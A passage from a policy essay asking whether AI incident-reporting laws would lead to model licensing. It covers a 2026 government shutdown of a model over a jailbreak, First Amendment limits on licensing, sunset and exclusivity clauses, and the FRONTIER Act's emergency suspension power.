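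The events fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence that a reporting rule would have prevented the shutdown. The government already had plenty of information about Fable because it had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, along with the UK's AI security institute and private testers. Anthropic puts the combined effort at thousands of hours. SB 53 wouldn't have helped either, because a jailbreak that researchers find before it does harm isn't one of the four kinds of incident that the state laws cover.

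Officials lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. A reporting rule built on such a scale could require developers to report each serious jailbreak with a score and a plan to fix it within a few days. This would give officials an option between ignoring a warning and pulling a model off the market.

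Under a rule like that, a secretary could still use the export-control power within hours. The rule's main effect would be to make doing so harder to justify. Members of both parties had already objected to the way Commerce proceeded. A bipartisan letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the directive a significant new application of export controls, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained that major policies were reaching companies through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. If a public procedure had been in force, critics could also have asked why Lutnick hadn't used it.

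Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting rule makes a licensing law somewhat more likely but improvised control much less likely.

| Outcome over the next few years | Without a reporting rule | With a reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by statute | 10% | 15% |
| Improvised control, such as secret letters | 40% | 25% |
| Neither | 50% | 60% |

The rule raises the chance of statutory licensing by 5 percentage points (the slope effect) but lowers the chance of improvised control by 15, so the chance that developers need some kind of permission falls from 50% to 40%. Opponents who think both outcomes are equally bad should therefore support the rule. They should oppose it only if they think a licensing law is more than three times as bad as improvised control. A law might well last longer and cover more companies than a letter to one developer, but it would probably give a company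 more than 90 minutes' notice and a way to appeal.

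## Legal barriers and drafting choices that can stop the slide

Opponents of licensing have less reason to fight a reporting law if something else would keep it from leading to licensing. Volokh makes this argument about guns in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Some voters like gun registration but oppose it because they fear it would lead to confiscation. If courts firmly protected a right to own guns, those voters could support registration. A constitutional right can therefore help modest laws pass as well as block drastic ones.

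In the earlier example, licensing had a 30% chance with a reporting law and a 22% chance without one, and the expected harm of 4 outweighed the direct benefit of 3. Suppose a constitutional right would defeat half of all attempts at licensing. The chances fall to 15% and 11%, and the expected harm falls to 2, which is less than the benefit, so the reporting law is worth passing. A clause in the reporting law would change only the chance of licensing with the law, because the clause exists only if the law passes. If it cut that chance from 30% to 20%, licensing would be less likely with the reporting law than without it.

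The wording of a barrier affects how long it lasts. Rizzo and Whitman argue that slides are more likely when a rule uses vague terms, or terms that are precise in theory but that officials lack the information to apply. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations has neither problem. The FRONTIER Act's test for a developer's precautions is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test has the second problem because nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well. Officials would probably reason by analogy from earlier cases, and their standard could drift.

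Sharp lines are vulnerable because they look arbitrary. If a state refuses to execute murderers with an IQ of 70 or below, a prosecutor can ask why the line isn't 69. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that a rule with a narrow exception for very strong cases may last longer than an absolute one, because the exception relieves the pressure to change the rule. But each exception could become a precedent for another in a slightly weaker case.

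### Whether the First Amendment blocks licensing

The most likely constitutional barrier to licensing in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A reporting law makes a company disclose information, while a licensing law may stop it from speaking until an official agrees, which courts call a prior restraint.

Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose information. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require a company to publish factual and uncontroversial information about its products if the duty reasonably serves a state interest and isn't unduly burdensome. For other disclosures, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2024, a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they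 defined hate speech and extremism, and found that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

Prior restraints face a harder test. To stop a newspaper from publishing, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", which it failed to do in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts are more lenient toward licensing schemes with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of its content, may not need these safeguards.

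This protects a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train a model probably count as speech, since engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. They think the weights probably don't, because trillions of numbers are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. They also conclude that courts would probably allow approval regulation, their term for licensing, even if the First Amendment covers models.

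Volokh has made an argument that could support a challenge to licensing, though he was writing about liability for what AI models produce. Mark and Scher cite his observation that the First Amendment covers even foreign propagandists and dead people, because their listeners benefit. If listeners' rights extend to a model's answers, a ban on releasing the model restricts its users' rights, whoever or whatever the speaker is. Mark and Scher reply that a person who hears a tree fall isn't hearing speech. But they accept that people who write with a model's help are speaking, and a challenger could use that concession.

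Compulsory safety tests could also change what a model says. Developers don't fully understand training, and a change meant to remove one behavior can alter others, including political slant. Mark and Scher see "a legitimate chance" that a court would treat the tests as regulating content and apply strict scrutiny. They expect the government to defend tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons more easily than tests for loss of control, a risk some judges may find too speculative.

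No court has yet ruled on a license to release a frontier model. The main AI disclosure case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to MLex (2026), he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but not a likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

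xAI appealed, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that could undo such laws nationwide. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, has asked the appeals court to apply a relaxed standard to accurate information about commercial products. The direct effect of a win for xAI might be narrow, because xAI's motion made its free speech claim only about the law as applied to itself. SB 53 may also be easier to defend than AB 2013. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, treats SB 53's redactions for trade secrets as a safety valve.

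A climate case suggests which reporting duties the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, might allow. The court let California make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The challengers had argued that the state was compelling speech on controversial policy matters (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). An AI incident report resembles the emissions figures because it describes something that happened. A published assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to the paused risk reports, so a duty to publish one may be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

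Courts reached different results on two state restrictions. A federal appeals court sided with xAI and paused Minnesota's ban on AI tools for making fake nude images, CBS News reports in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) had criticized the ban as badly targeted. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a judge declined to block California's limits on addictive feeds, ruling that personalized feeds for minors aren't speech. Neither case involved a risk of mass deaths, which would strengthen the government's legal position.

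The First Amendment is therefore an unreliable barrier to licensing. A court could even strike down the duty to publish safety frameworks and uphold a license for releasing weights, because a framework written in English for the public is clearly speech, while a file of weights may not be. Volokh adds that recognizing a right can change attitudes and lead judges to expand it, so a ruling that protected model releases might later bring down reporting duties too. The four safeguards would probably do more to shape a licensing law than to prevent one. They would rule out a system that ran on private letters without criteria or appeals.

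### What a bill's drafters can do

Legislators who want reports but not licenses can also write barriers into the reporting law. The simplest is a disclaimer stating that nothing in the law authorizes licensing. This prevents officials from stretching the law's wording to require licenses. In a federal law, it would add little protection beyond the major questions doctrine. It also doesn't stop agencies from requiring licenses under other statutes, which is how the disclaimer of June 2026 failed. A stronger version would forbid agencies to require approval under any existing law.

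A sunset date makes a reporting law expire unless legislators renew it. This counters status quo bias. In the earlier example, only 40% of legislators would choose the law afresh, but the bias raised its support to just over 50%, so it survived. If the scheduled expiry makes "no rule" the status quo instead, support falls to about 33% and the law lapses. But legislators may still see the existing law as the status quo and vote to keep it.

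Renewal also gives people who want a stronger law a bill to amend. Congress let its assault weapons ban expire after ten years, but it renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. That law, passed in 2008 with an expiry date, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that must cooperate. An AI reporting law that came up for renewal just after an accident could grow in the same way.

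Limits on the use of reported data are meant to block the cost-lowering slope. Since 2004, Congress has required the FBI to destroy its records of approved gun purchases within 24 hours of the background check, so that they can't become the registry Volokh describes. But a legislature can lift such limits in an emergency. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, and the Census Bureau helped the government locate Japanese Americans for internment. A strict limit on AI reports would also defeat part of their purpose, since officials who learned of a dangerous model couldn't act on it. And it would do little to block the slope if reports cover only about 9% of the cost of licensing, as in the earlier estimate.

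Covering only a short list of companies reduces the number that could need a license, and it works best against an equality slope that would spread the rules to smaller firms. It doesn't protect the companies on the list, and may even make them easier to license, because a handful of firms has few allies and can be supervised by few officials. A numerical threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, without anyone voting for the change.

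Denying the agency any power to make rules blocks mission creep more firmly than a disclaimer, but technical definitions go out of date, so the legislature must keep amending the law, and each new bill is a chance to add more requirements. The FRONTIER Act instead grants a rulemaking power that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls "narrow", yet an official would set minimum requirements for every safety framework and review them yearly. A framework must cover how the company decides whether to deploy a model, and the company must follow it. An ambitious official could therefore try to write a condition for release into the minimum requirements, although a court might well reject an attempt to require official approval.

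### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The last device is an exclusivity clause, which makes one procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, attaches one to a new emergency power. That power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

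The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time and gives the reasons in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must reach a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

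A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

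Under the exclusivity clause, no federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried. Supporters can fairly call this a cap on executive power. In June 2026 Anthropic got about 90 minutes' notice and no hearing. Under section 8 it would have received a statement of the government's objections and the conditions for bringing the model back online. The power to stop a model might also act as the narrow exception that Rizzo and Whitman recommend, since a government that can stop the rare dangerous model has less need to license all of them.

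Section 8 also differs from licensing because a suspended developer who hears nothing more from officials can resume when the order lapses.

Opponents can answer that the bill containing the reporting duties also includes a power to suspend models by order, which is much of what they feared. Outside verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, so reports required by the law could trigger a suspension. An order can also make release depend on specified safeguards. If an order is renewed repeatedly, a developer could spend a year needing the Secretary's agreement to release one model.

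The trigger is also loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" has to mean more than that. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has published methods for one, which gives the department a reason not to publish any.

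Comparing section 8 with the four safeguards that Mark and Scher list shows where it is weakest.

| Safeguard | What section 8 provides | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Harm above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No minimum probability |
| Prompt decision | A ruling within 30 days of a hearing request | The Secretary can choose the hearing officer |
| Access to a court | Fast review of final orders in Washington, D.C. | No review of provisional orders, except for constitutional claims |
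| Burden on the government | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | In court, the developer must show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful |

The limit on court review matters most. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. A section 8 order of the same length would end while still provisional, so no court could decide whether the evidence justified it.

The exclusivity clause also has a gap because it covers only restrictions that rest, at least in substantial part, on imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce justified its June letter by the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. A future Secretary could give that reason again and use export law, without section 8's deadlines or hearing. The clause would therefore restrain officials who claim that a model could kill thousands of people, but might not restrain those who claim a lesser danger. A judge could examine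 whether the stated reason was the real one, but only if the developer sued.

Which reading is right depends on what the government can already do. If courts would uphold the June controls, section 8 mostly limits an existing power. But courts might strike the controls down, given the doubts about treating access to a model as an export, and section 8 would then give the government a lawful power it now lacks. An opponent of licensing should want the clause more in the first case. In both cases, closing the gap for other national security grounds would make the bill better for that opponent.

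Opponents of licensing will probably prefer the bill's treatment of the states. Its ban on new state duties seems to cover requirements to get approval before training or releasing a model, so it would probably rule out a state licensing law.

### Whether a legislature can bind its successors

All these clauses are ordinary law, and a later legislature can repeal them. The Supreme Court has held since the early nineteenth century that one legislature can't limit the powers of the next. As a safeguard, Section 8 provides that no other law authorizes a restriction unless that law "expressly refers to this section". But in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Court said that a later Congress can override such a requirement by implication. The provision should still prevent an agency from using a phrase in an old statute to justify a restriction.

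A barrier can shrink the slope effect by making licensing harder, even if it can't make licensing impossible, so this objection isn't decisive. Repealing a clause takes a public vote, usually 60 senators and the president's signature, and members who promised that reporting wouldn't lead to licensing have to break that promise openly. An official can stretch a vague phrase without any of that. The clauses are therefore much better at stopping agencies than legislatures, which is a serious limit because legislators or ministers made the decision in most of the older cases.

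A legal barrier may be useful even if Congress later repeals it in a crisis. Suppose an AI accident kills hundreds of people and Congress repeals the exclusivity clause to pass a licensing law. An accident that large would probably have led to licensing even without a reporting law, so little of that outcome should be attributed to the slippery slope. The clause needs to stop only the weaker pressures toward licensing that reporting itself creates, such as a small cost saving or an official's wish for more authority.

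California voters can bind future legislatures in a way that legislators can't. The legislature generally needs the voters' consent to change a law passed by ballot initiative, unless the initiative says otherwise. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies used an initiative to keep their drivers classified as independent contractors, and legislators can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote. AI companies could seek a similar measure that allows reporting duties and forbids licensing. But they would have to win a statewide vote at a time when most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a badly drafted measure would be as hard to fix as to repeal.
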